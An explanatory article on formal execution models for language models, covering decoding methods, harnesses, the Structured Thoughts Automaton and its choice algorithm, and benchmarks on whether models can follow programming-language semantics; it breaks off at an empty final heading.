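# Formal execution models for language models: sampling algorithms, pipeline languages and inspectable traces

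## What an execution model for a language model specifies

An execution model for a language model is a precise statement of what goes into the model, how text comes out of it and what happens to that text afterwards. This definition comes from *Structured Thoughts Automaton* (Vanderbruggen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), which found that the formal side of running language models had until then received little attention. Ordinary programming languages have long had execution models, which fix the order in which a machine carries out a program's statements and what each one does to memory. These rules let a programmer prove properties of a program before running it. Language models are harder to reason about in this way because one of the steps is a random draw from a distribution that nobody wrote by hand.

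### Next-token generation

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and produces, often a word or part of one, and a typical vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. If the only candidates after "The cat sat on the" were "mat", "sofa" and "roof", a model might assign them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

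Generating text also requires a way to choose a token from these probabilities. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) therefore defines a language model as a conditional distribution over next tokens paired with a sampling function, which takes this distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns one token. If the three probabilities are laid end to end on a line, "mat" covers 0 to 0.5, "sofa" covers 0.5 to 0.8, and "roof" covers the rest, so a random number of 0.62 always returns "sofa". All the randomness comes from the list of numbers given to the function, so software that records the list can reproduce the text, provided the arithmetic behind the probabilities is also repeatable.

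Generation is a loop around this pair:

1. The software converts the prompt (the input text) into tokens.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The sampling function returns one token.
4. The software appends that token to the input.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the sampling function returns a special end-of-text token or the output reaches a length limit.

The probability of a whole text follows from the probabilities of its parts:

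P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". If "sofa" has probability 0.3 and a full stop after it has probability 0.9, the two together have probability 0.27. The formula is an identity of probability theory. It implies that drawing one token at a time from the unmodified probabilities gives an exact sample from the model's distribution over whole texts, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains. Listing the probability of every text would be infeasible, because with 50,000 tokens there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens. But a hundred next-token distributions are enough to fix the probability of any one of them.

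The model must also eventually produce the end-of-text token with probability one for the product formula to define a proper distribution over finite texts. Otherwise, the model places some probability on texts that never end. In practice, a length limit forces generation to stop, but it sometimes cuts a text off in the middle.

The product of many probabilities quickly becomes very small. For a hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each, it is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Software therefore adds the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities. The same hundred tokens have a total natural log-probability of about −69. The network produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive,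 so every token in the vocabulary receives a probability above zero, even if it makes no sense in context.

A probability of 0.7 for a token is an estimate that the token follows such a context 70% of the time in text like the training data. As Aboulalaâ stresses, no term in the training objective refers to the world. A false sentence that many people write can therefore have a high probability.

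### Decoding methods

A decoding method uses the model's probabilities to choose a token or a whole text. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output. It tends to produce flat prose and to get stuck repeating phrases, because each repetition makes another more probable.

Temperature, a positive number T, sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the toy probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and a very large T makes all tokens nearly equally likely.

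Every token keeps some probability at any temperature above zero. If the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it is conditioned on it. Truncation methods address this by discarding the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probability of the rest to zero and rescales. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, so it keeps fewer tokens when the model's distribution is peaked and more when it is flat.

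| Method | "mat" | "sofa" | "roof" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

When a system combines these operations, their order matters. With p = 0.6 and temperature 0.5, applying the temperature first raises the probability of "mat" to 0.66, which exceeds p, so "mat" is the only token that can be drawn. If truncation comes first, both "mat" and "sofa" remain. Temperature conventionally comes first, but an exact execution model has to state the order.

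Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts. At each step it extends them by one token and keeps the results with the highest sums of log-probabilities. Suppose that "mat" has probability 0.5 and "sofa" 0.3, and that the best next token has probability 0.4 after "mat" and 0.9 after "sofa". Greedy decoding chooses "mat" and ends with a pair of probability 0.20. A beam of width two keeps both words and finds the "sofa" pair, which has probability 0.27. Long texts accumulate more negative terms than short ones, so implementations often normalise the sum for length. Beam search suits translation, where the input largely determines the output. In open-ended writing, the most probable text tends to be short and dull. Aboulalaâ reports that by 2026 beam search had disappeared from conversational systems, which use temperature and top-p sampling instead. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer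 that publishes its models' weights, documents a temperature of 0.6 and a p of 0.95.

Users of the largest commercial models have been losing these controls. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4.1 would not accept temperature and top-p in the same request. OpenRouter (2026), a reseller of model access, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported for the later Claude Opus 4.7. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user posted an error message rejecting any temperature other than the default of 1. Log-probabilities are also harder to get. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message refusing them for reasoning models, although a participant still obtained some from GPT-5.1. An execution model that reads or alters the probabilities at each step therefore needs a model with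 public weights or a provider that exposes those probabilities.

### The three questions

Decoding determines only how the model generates tokens. An execution model must also specify how the input is assembled and what happens to the generated tokens, and two systems built on the same language model can differ completely in both.

A plain chatbot's software builds the input from a block of standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's newest message, with special tokens between them to mark where each part begins and whose text it is. It then samples tokens, typically with temperature and top-p, until the model produces the token that ends the reply. The software displays the reply and adds it to the stored conversation, which it uses to build the next input. Once the conversation outgrows the context window (the maximum number of tokens the model can take in), the software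 must remove part of it, and the execution model also specifies which part. Vanderbruggen and colleagues describe chatbots that cut from the middle, which preserves the opening instructions, and story-writing programs that cut from the beginning.

In a loop that calls tools, the input also contains a list of available tools and a format for requesting one. In ReAct, a widely copied prompting scheme, the model writes a thought, names a tool and supplies the tool's input. Generation must then stop, because the next piece of text has to come from the tool. The software parses what the model wrote, often with a regular expression (a pattern for matching text), runs the tool, appends the result to the input and calls the model again. One of the options on the list ends the loop. A program that makes several model or tool calls and passes data between them is a pipeline. An agent is a pipeline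 in which the model's output, which a chatbot would show to a person, decides which tool the program runs next.

Developers usually call the software around a model a harness. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the term covers the tools a model can reach, what it remembers between requests and how its context is managed. The harness can greatly affect a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3%.

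OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later measured a gap of the same kind. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort scored 62.7% with a minimal harness that let it carry forward notes of its choice, and 98.6% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning and compacted long histories. Both comparisons changed reasoning preservation and compaction together, so they do not show how much each contributed, but they do show that a score depends on how the model's input is assembled as well as on the model.

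### Automata and operational semantics

To make the answers to the three questions exact, computer scientists have two old tools. The first is the automaton, an abstract machine that moves between states as it reads symbols. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. This one accepts whole numbers:

```
start  --digit-->  number
number --digit-->  number     (accept if the input ends in "number")
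```

A finite automaton cannot check that brackets match to any depth, because it would need a separate state for every possible count of open brackets. A pushdown automaton adds a stack, a pile of marks of which the machine can touch only the top one. Two rules then suffice:

```
read "(" : push a mark onto the stack
read ")" : pop a mark, or reject if the stack is empty
```

The machine accepts if the stack is empty at the end. On the input "(())", the stack grows to two marks and shrinks back to none. Pushdown automata recur in work on language models because program code, nested lists and forms with sub-questions all have this bracket-like structure. Software can run a pushdown automaton alongside the generation loop and give probability zero to any token for which the automaton has no legal move. When several moves are legal, something outside the automaton, such as a language model,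 has to pick one.

Operational semantics describes how a program runs by means of rules that say how its state changes. Each rule takes a pair, the code still to run and the current contents of memory, to the next such pair. Two steps of a small program look like this:

```
(x := 2 + 3, memory)  →  (x := 5, memory)
(x := 5, memory)      →  (finished, memory with x = 5)
```

A call to a language model is handled by one more rule. Under this rule, an instruction to store the model's reply to prompt p in x becomes an instruction to store the text w in x. The probability of this step is the probability that the model and its decoding method give to w after p. A run's trace is the sequence of states it passes through, together with the sampled outputs and tool results. A deterministic program has one trace for each input, while a program that samples has many, and the rules determine which ones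 are possible.

Proofs about such programs usually go rule by rule. If a property holds at the start and no rule can break it, it holds throughout every run, whatever text the model returns and however the model produces it. For example, to show that a program never sends a password to a web search, one can check that no rule moves the password into a search request.

The generation loop is a state machine of this kind. Aboulalaâ points out that the state of a model with a context window of L tokens is the last L tokens, and that each step drops the oldest token and adds a newly drawn one. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of several thousand, there are far too many states to list or inspect. An execution model puts a second state machine around this one that is small enough to write out on a page.

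### Running a program and describing one

Consider a two-line program:

```
at most 3 times: ask the model for one point, on one line
then: ask the model for an answer, on one line
```

An interpreter, the software that runs a program, can execute these lines. It keeps the count, calls the model once for each line of output, stops each call at the line break and moves on to the answer after at most three points. Someone can also paste the two lines into a prompt, ask the model to follow them and let it write the whole output in a single call. In that case nothing executes the program. The model produces text that is probable after a description of the program, though the result may look the same.

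Vanderbruggen and colleagues described a nested questionnaire to GPT-3 in its prompt. The model kept to the format for a few lines, then began to add stray blank lines and comments, and often generated new prompts after the blanks. The team switched to reading the output line by line, with software configuring the model separately for each line. GPT-3 is an old model, and they note that training a model on a particular format can make it follow that format impressively well. Such training makes violations rarer but does not rule them out, because softmax gives every token some probability, and top-k and top-p discard unlikely tokens without checking whether they break a rule of the program.

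Many working agents mix the two arrangements. In a ReAct loop, an interpreter runs the loop and calls the tools, but the format for requesting a tool is only described in the prompt. The interpreter can guarantee that only tools on its list run, but not that the model's next line will be a request it can parse.

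## The Structured Thoughts Automaton: prompts compiled to automata

The Structured Thoughts Automaton (STA) relies much less on the prompt than a ReAct loop does. An interpreter writes the label of every line, counts the items in every list and carries data from one prompt to the next. The language model fills in the text and chooses among the continuations the program allows. Tristan Vanderbruggen, Chunhua Liao, Peter Pirkelbauer and Pei-Hung Lin developed STA in 2023 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. STA is part of AutoCog (Automaton & Cognition), their Python framework, which treats programs and tools such as search engines as objects that can call one another.

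### Why the format moved into software

The project started on LangChain, a library for chaining prompts and tools that includes ReAct agents. GPT-3 had no difficulty reading nested data there, such as ten search results, each with a title, an address and a description. It lost the format only when it had to write nested answers, so Vanderbruggen and colleagues switched to reading its output one line at a time.

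The team's other motive was to support small models. The weights of Meta's LLaMA had leaked, and its 7-billion-parameter version fitted in 4 GB of memory when each weight was compressed to four bits, but it could not work with LangChain's prompts. Large companies could get around this by fine-tuning models (training them further) on their own formats. The team wanted programs that would run on any next-token model, even without fine-tuning. They ran their programs on GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, GPT-2 and the compressed LLaMA.

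Because generation stops at each line break, the software must determine after each sentence whether a list is finished, for example when the list may hold up to ten sentences. The team first made this decision greedily, one token at a time. They later wrote the choice algorithm, which uses the model to score each permitted continuation and returns the best one.

### Questionnaires, formats and channels

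An STA program names an entry point, may declare its own formats and then lists its prompts. Each prompt is a questionnaire whose fields each have a name, a format and a short description in English. A field with a maximum count is a list. Fields can contain other fields, so a completed questionnaire is a document of nested lists and records whose innermost values are text.

The English descriptions don't affect what the interpreter does. It copies them into a header at the top of the model's input, along with the task, the layout of the questionnaire and an explanation of each format. The model's input therefore includes a description of the program, much as it would in LangChain. But after the header, the interpreter itself writes out the form and calls the model separately for each blank.

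The format of a field determines how the interpreter makes that call. There are three basic kinds:

- `text` is free text. Narrower formats derived from it differ only in their settings. In the published example, a `thought` has at most 15 tokens at a temperature of 1.0, and a `sentence` has at most 50 tokens at 0.7.
- `enum` restricts the answer to a list of options, from which the choice algorithm picks one.
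- `regex` restricts the answer to a pattern, such as a number, a telephone number or a file path.

Channels bring data into a questionnaire before the model completes it. A copy channel fills a field from the program's inputs or from the latest document that a prompt produced. An append channel adds to what is already there, and a call channel runs another program or a tool and stores the result. Copy and call channels can also be mapped over a list, so that the interpreter makes one questionnaire for each item. Two mapped channels with lists of three and four items produce twelve questionnaires, which the model completes independently.

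The last line of a prompt is a `next` or an `exit` statement. `next` lists the prompts that may follow, with an optional limit on how often the program can go to each. If it lists several, the choice algorithm picks one. `exit` ends the program and returns the fields it names.

Every prompt runs in the same order:

1. The interpreter executes the copy and append channels in the order in which the program declares them.
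2. It executes the call channels.
3. It goes through the remaining fields, calling the model for each blank and wherever the questionnaire can branch.
4. It follows the `next` or `exit` statement.

Vanderbruggen and colleagues compare a prompt to a basic block, a compiler term for a run of instructions with one entry and one exit. Data enters only at the top and control leaves only at the bottom, so a programmer can see what a prompt depends on by reading its channels. The team also wants the fields that channels fill to come before the blanks, without gaps, so that the interpreter could send a model provider one unbroken text followed by an automaton for the rest, which the provider could run on its own servers. The 2023 implementation did not need this rule, but the team expected later, faster versions to rely on it.

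### From questionnaire to pushdown automaton

The published example answers a question and then improves the answer by editing it. In simplified notation, with the limits that the team used, its central prompt looks like this:

```
prompt edit
  channels:  question  <- program input
             draft     <- latest answer
  fields:    question      text
             draft         sentence, up to 2
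             problems      record, up to 2
                identify   sentence
                consider   thought, up to 3
             answer        sentence, up to 2
             issues        thought
  next:      edit (at most 2 rounds) or submit
```

The interpreter compiles these fields to a pushdown automaton. Each field corresponds to a state, entering a nested record pushes a mark onto the stack, and leaving the record pops it. Where a state has only one legal successor, the interpreter moves there without consulting the model. Branches occur where a list can either continue or end, and after the last field:

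| Line just completed | Stack | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| `draft` | empty | first problem |
| `identify` | one mark | first `consider` |
| first or second `consider` | one mark | another `consider`, or the end of the record |
| third `consider` | one mark | the end of the record |
| end of the first problem | empty | second problem, or `answer` |
| first `answer` | empty | second `answer`, or `issues` |
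| `issues` | empty | `edit` or `submit` |

The stack is convenient but not necessary. Every list has a maximum length and the source code fixes the depth of nesting, so a questionnaire has finitely many possible shapes, and a finite automaton could recognise them all. It would need separate states for the first and second problems, while the pushdown automaton can reuse the same states for both. A stack would be necessary only if a field could contain a copy of itself, as a bracketed expression can contain another, which the language does not allow.

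### A run of the example program

The program has three prompts. `initial` drafts an answer, `edit` revises it and `submit` returns it. Vanderbruggen and colleagues call `submit` a "ghost" prompt. It does not query the model and exists only to give the program a single exit.

| Prompt | What the interpreter fixes | What the model writes | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| `initial` | Copies in the question, limits both lists, then goes to `edit` | Up to 3 thoughts and 2 sentences of answer | When to end each list |
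| `edit` | Copies in the question and the latest answer, limits every list and the number of rounds | Problems, ideas for solving them, a new answer and a remark on remaining issues | When to end each list, and whether to edit again or submit |
| `submit` | Copies in the latest answer and returns it | Nothing | Nothing |

The team asked GPT-3.5 to explain the phases of a compiler, the software that translates code into a form a machine can run. In `initial`, the interpreter filled in the question field, and the model wrote its thoughts and a two-sentence answer that named the usual phases. The only successor of `initial` is `edit`, so the program would have gone there however good the answer was.

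In `edit`, the interpreter copied in the question and the two sentences, then opened the first problem. GPT-3.5 wrote that the answer was too technical for a general audience. Its first idea was to leave out inessential details, and it twice chose to add another idea, first simpler language and then an example of one phase. The list of ideas was then full, and the model moved on to the new answer instead of opening a second problem. It ended the answer after one line, wrote in the last field that the answer was complete, and picked `submit`.

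This remark agrees with the choice that followed because it is part of the text the model conditions on when it picks the next prompt, which makes `submit` more probable. No rule of the program connects the two. The interpreter never reads the remark and would also have accepted `edit`.

Vanderbruggen and colleagues were amused that GPT-3 always described explanations of compilers as too technical or too complicated. The program may be part of the reason. They list the points in this run where the model had a choice, and the first comes after the first idea for solving the first problem. The model therefore had to give at least one problem and could not report that the draft was fine. An automaton that guarantees a complete form can force a model to invent content to fill it.

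The limits also bound the length of a run. With the settings above, the model writes at most 5 lines in `initial` and 11 in each round of `edit`, so at most 27 lines over two rounds. Their token limits allow at most 755 tokens of free text in total. A programmer can calculate these bounds before running the program, and they hold for any model. But the language does not require a limit on returning to a prompt, and a program without one could go on editing forever.

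### What was missing in 2023

The example program used every feature of the language that worked when the preprint appeared. Call and mapped channels were planned but not yet implemented, so a program could not consult a search engine or run another program. `enum` could only pick the next prompt, because programmers could not declare their own options or take them from a list in the data. `regex` had no sampling algorithm, but the team planned to adapt beam search to explore only texts that match the pattern. They considered `regex` and data-driven options essential for properly probing what models can do.

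Each program was also a single procedure. The team wanted to add functions that share some context with the code that calls them, but had not worked out how these would combine with the parallel questionnaires that mapped channels create. Their code was slow because it ran the full model from scratch for every prediction, which they called "atrociously inefficient".

The choice algorithm needs the probability of every possible next token, but OpenAI's interface did not supply the full list. The team still attributes the branches in the GPT-3.5 run to the choice algorithm, but does not explain how the software picked them. The run on the compressed LLaMA, for which the team had the full probabilities, is therefore safer evidence that the method works as described.

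### Testing the claims

The evidence for STA consists of two transcripts. Vanderbruggen and colleagues report no success rates, timings or comparison with another system on the same task. They mention that tiny changes in wording can completely change a result. In one similar run, GPT-3 used metaphors to make its answer accessible and produced a story about a chef cutting vegetables, which had little to do with compilers.

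They call the execution model "reliable" in a narrow sense. In the abstract of *Cognitive Programming Model for Reliable and Inspectable Automated Decision Making*, a later poster on AutoCog, Vanderbruggen and Sottile define the word as reliable execution, meaning that the software can always parse the output. They explicitly exclude the correctness of the answer and leave making correct answers more likely to further work.

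The LLaMA transcript shows that a valid document with every field in its place can still have poor content. The model answered the same question about compilers using a similar program. It named "the semantic phase" as the problem with its draft, which is not a problem. Several of its sentences break off in the middle, as expected when only a token limit defines a sentence. The revised answer begins with a line about semantic checks and then turns to building a house and the owner's budget. A mistake in the program made matters worse. The last field was named `ready`, but its description was a question about whether any issues were left, so "yes" could mean either that the answer was ready or that it was not. LLaMA filled the field with another fragment about compilers and picked `submit`.

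This is still useful to a programmer, because an STA program never receives a reply that its parser cannot read, while a LangChain agent has to cope with such replies. Vanderbruggen and colleagues note that when a model does not understand, the program gets random output instead of crashing. The disadvantage is that an answer about house building, if placed in the right field, passes to the next prompt without the error that a malformed reply would raise, so catching it requires checking the content.

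"Formalized" also needs qualifying. The paper gives a grammar for the language, a diagram of the automaton, a prose description of the execution order and Python code for the choice algorithm. It gives no operational-semantics transition rules and proves no theorem. The grammar also does not match the example. In the grammar, a copy channel names one source prompt and then uses the keyword `from` for the field. In the example, the keyword is `source`, it comes before the prompt, and the channel names two prompts. A reader can easily guess what the example means, but a parser built strictly from the published grammar would reject it.

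The preprint's title claims the first formalized execution model for language models. That claim is hard to sustain in the broad sense that Vanderbruggen and colleagues give the term, covering input, sampling and output, because LMQL, a query language for prompts from 2022, already combined a prompt language with control over which tokens the model could produce. They acknowledge this, but say that STA differs in having a stricter syntax and programs that span several prompts. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that STA made the execution model an object of study in its own right and compiled each prompt to an automaton whose branches the language model picks.

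### What became of AutoCog

The preprint was marked as submitted for peer review. *Automaton & Cognition*, a third party's copy of the code on GitHub, includes an early description of the project that gives the venue as CGO-24, the 2024 edition of a conference on code generation and optimisation. Neither that description nor the poster mentions an acceptance, and the paper seems to have remained a preprint.

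The system had changed considerably by May 2024. According to the poster by Vanderbruggen and Sottile (2024), the programming language was now called Structured Thoughts, and STA was one stage in compiling it. For each prompt and set of input data, the compiler now produced a finite thought automaton, a graph without loops that contains three kinds of action. The software inserts known text, has the model choose from a set of values, or has it complete a passage using a variant of beam search. The early project description reports a first experiment with these automata, which tried to force an untrained model to write numbers in a fixed pattern with commas and two decimals, the sort of restriction that the `regex` format was meant to allow.

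The 2023 interpreter kept to each branch it picked. The 2024 version also explores alternative routes through the automaton, stores the tokens and their probabilities in a tree, and takes the most probable path as the solution. This can help when a promising first step leads to an improbable continuation. It also needs much more computation, since ten successive branches with two options each give 1,024 paths. Vanderbruggen and Sottile listed pruning the tree among their current work, described the engine as too slow for production and planned a replacement in C++.

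It is unclear whether they built it. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the AutoCog repository was created in April 2023 and its last recorded change was in April 2024, when it had seven tagged versions. When the index last updated this record, in September 2024, the repository had 16 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, so AutoCog evidently had few users by then.

### Could the model run the program itself?

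The automaton would be unnecessary if a model could follow a program from its description alone. Vanderbruggen and colleagues found limited evidence of this in an informal test. They wrote a program that allowed ten thoughts, but changed the header to tell GPT-3.5 to write five. In about a dozen tries, the model followed the header and never wrote more than five, although the automaton let it continue.

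Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the general ability systematically in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, gives a model a program and the formal rules of the language it is written in, and the model must work out what the program does. The language is a small version of C with integers, assignments, conditions and loops. The rules come in two notations. In small-step operational semantics, each rule describes one tiny operation, while in K a rule covers a larger step.

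A model could succeed on ordinary programs by using what it learned about C in training instead of the rules. The researchers therefore changed the rules in two ways. In the swapped version, familiar operators trade meanings, so that `+` subtracts and `x = 5 + 2` sets `x` to 3. In the version with new symbols, letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. A model that follows the rules should do equally well on both. To check that the models could read the notation, the researchers first had them match rules to English descriptions, and most scored close to 100%.

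There were 492 programs in three sets. The researchers adapted the simplest set by hand from coding exercises, with a median length of 19 lines. A language model translated the second set from competition solutions (106 lines), and a fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs, produced the third (794 lines). The following scores are the percentages of hand-adapted programs for which a model correctly predicted the final values of all variables, using the small-step rules:

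| Model | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning step by step | 81 | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

DeepSeek-Qwen lost 92 points when the operators swapped meanings, far more than the 40 to 60 points reported in the abstract, but only 18 with the new symbols. It could therefore apply unfamiliar rules reasonably well but failed when they contradicted what it had learned. Notation also mattered, since QwQ scored 7% on swapped operators with the small-step rules and 71% with K. The conclusion in the paper's title fits most of the eleven models on these short programs, but not the best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score hardly dropped.

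Gemini also scored lower on longer programs. On the random programs with small-step rules, it scored 69% with standard operators, 39% with swapped operators and 47% with new symbols. It scored slightly higher, 73%, with no rules.

The hardest task, and the closest to what an interpreter does, was to write out the complete trace of a hand-adapted program, with every rule applied and every intermediate state. Only four models got any trace entirely right. Gemini did best, with 32% on the standard small-step rules and 35% on both altered versions. A model can score this low and still be highly accurate on individual steps, because one mistake makes the whole trace wrong. If a model got each step right 95% of the time, independently, it would complete 20 steps, the median length of these traces, without a mistake in only about 36% of runs.

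All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not establish what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. A questionnaire is also easier to follow than a C program, because it requires only counting to three and keeping track of indentation, in a notation that does not contradict anything the model has learned. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about long programs and unusual rules than about STA's own example. It does show that a model's grasp of each rule in isolation poorly predicts whether it can apply the rules through a whole run.

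A model might understand the rules in PLSemanticsBench and still fail, because long traces are demanding to write. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) addressed this objection in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* with a task that needs only a short answer. The model states whether a program runs successfully or stops with an error and, if there is an error, which rule applies. They took 491 of the earlier programs and made five faulty copies of each, 2,455 in all. The faults were a `break` or a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a modulo (remainder) by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable. An answer counted as correct only if it also identified the right rule.

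The tests covered only models with public weights, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families. On the hand-adapted programs, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B was one of the three strongest models. With the small-step rules, it scored 98% on standard operators, 71% on swapped ones and 88% on new symbols. On the random programs, the same three scores were 90%, 57% and 57%. Shortening the answer thus made the standard task easy for this model but did not remove its dependence on familiar meanings.

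Across all the models, however, the median loss on the hand-adapted programs was larger with new symbols (32 points) than with swapped operators (19 points), the opposite of what PLSemanticsBench had found. The choice of faults is one possible explanation, since two of the five involve the keywords `break` and `continue`, which the new symbols replace and the swap leaves unchanged. Reasoning also made a difference. With the K rules, Ministral 3 14B lost 58 points with the new symbols when it answered directly and 8 when it reasoned step by step, while its loss with swapped operators rose from 15 to 20.

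Some mistakes were slight, such as when DeepSeek-Qwen correctly recognised a modulo by zero in a five-line program but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. Approving a faulty program is a more serious mistake for a model acting as an interpreter. This was the most common mistake on the translated programs, where it made up 695 of DeepSeek-Qwen's 822 errors. A conventional interpreter that implements the rules stops at any of these faults when execution reaches it, whatever symbols the language uses.

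## Letting the model choose between fixed options

At each branch of an STA program, the interpreter must get one of a few fixed texts, such as "edit" or "submit". The choice algorithm scores these texts and always returns one of them. If the model wrote freely and the interpreter searched its reply for these texts, the reply might contain more than one of them, or none. Vanderbruggen and colleagues call the choice algorithm "the one trick" that makes STA possible.

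### The choice algorithm

The algorithm splits each candidate into tokens and stores the candidates in a prefix tree, where texts that begin with the same tokens share a path until they diverge. At every node it obtains the next-token probabilities from the model, and it multiplies the probabilities along each path. It then takes the root of order n of each product, where n is the number of tokens in the candidate, and returns the candidate with the largest result:

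```
choose(prompt, candidates):
    build a prefix tree from the candidates' tokens
    visit(root, prompt, 1)
    return the candidate whose last node has the
           largest product ^ (1 / depth)

visit(node, text, product):
    node.product = product
    p = next-token probabilities after text
    for each child of node:
        visit(child, text + child.token, product × p[child.token])
```

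Suppose that "submit" is a single token with probability 0.30, while "edit" consists of two tokens, "ed" and "it":

```
root
 |-- "submit"  0.30          product 0.30    score 0.30
 |-- "ed"      0.50
      |-- "it" 0.40          product 0.20    score 0.447
```

The square root of 0.20 is 0.447, so the algorithm picks "edit". Without the root it would pick "submit", which the model would write 1.5 times as often as "edit". The paper describes the algorithm as finding the "most likely" completion, but with the root it finds the one whose token probabilities have the highest geometric mean.

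Vanderbruggen and colleagues contrast their method with perplexity, which they found others often used for such choices. But perplexity is one divided by the same root they use as a score, so the candidate with the highest score always has the lowest perplexity (here 2.24 for "edit" and 3.33 for "submit"). *LUMOS* (2026), for example, still uses the formula to measure how strongly a model favours a given answer.

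The published code calls the model at every node, including the last token of each candidate, where it never uses the prediction. The example therefore takes four calls, although only those at the root and after "ed" matter. Ten options of five tokens each that share their first two tokens would take 33 calls, of which 23 are necessary. Each call also processes the whole prompt again. (The printed listing would not run at all, because the recursive call leaves out the model, so the team must have used a slightly different version.)

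Most of this computation is avoidable. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, computes a next-token distribution at every position of its input, so a single pass over the prompt and a candidate gives the probability of every token in that candidate. Candidates can also share computation. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 open models complete an eight-item depression questionnaire from each of 189 interviews. The software processed each interview only once for all the questions and answers. It then arranged the continuations in a tree and evaluated them together, with each token attending only to tokens on its own path. In the prompts Lin checked, the log-probabilities matched those from separate runs to within 0.0001.

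### Correcting for length

The raw product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model's output would begin with the candidate if it sampled without constraints. Each additional token can only lower this probability, so the raw product favours short options. That is appropriate if the program needs to know what the model would write, but unwanted if one option merely has a longer name.

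Taking the root removes the penalty for extra tokens, but it also rewards options whose later tokens are easy to predict. SGLang, a system for writing and running programs that call language models, uses the same average by default and documents this fault. In its example, the question is the capital of France and the options are "Paris" and "Antidisestablishmentarianism". If the model would normally answer in a full sentence, "Paris" might have a probability of only 0.05 as the first word. The first token of the long word might have a probability of one in a million, but if five nearly certain tokens follow, the sixth root of the product is about 0.1, so the long word scores higher than "Paris".

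STA's branches seem vulnerable to the same problem. The header spells out every field label, so once the model has the beginning of a label, the rest is probably close to certain. For example, suppose a one-token option has probability 0.7, and a five-token label has a first token with probability 0.3 and four more that are certain. The label's score is the fifth root of 0.3, or about 0.79, which beats the one-token option's 0.7 even though that option is more than twice as probable.

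The average also depends on the tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out that two models that give every text the same probability can still receive different scores if they divide the text differently. EleutherAI's evaluation software therefore divides the log-probability by the number of bytes, which for plain English is the number of characters. This reverses the ranking in the example again. "Submit" has a log-probability of −1.20 over six characters, or −0.20 each, while "edit" has −1.61 over four, or −0.40 each.

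No rule was best across all recent measurements. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that averaging per character often beat averaging per token on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday knowledge, although some of its fine-tuned models did better with the token average. In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, dividing scores by length in bytes unexpectedly lowered most models' accuracy on tasks where the answers differed slightly in length.

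Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared scoring rules on 26 models of two billion parameters each in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, to find which rule best tracks a model's progress during training. They judged the rules by whether scores rise steadily, are clearly distinguishable from chance and rank the models consistently. Character normalisation led narrowly, winning 55% of its comparisons. These criteria measure how useful a benchmark is, so the results are only indirect evidence about how a program should choose a branch.

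A programmer can avoid choosing between the raw product and its root by giving all the options the same number of tokens, because the two then always produce the same ranking.

### Different wordings of one answer

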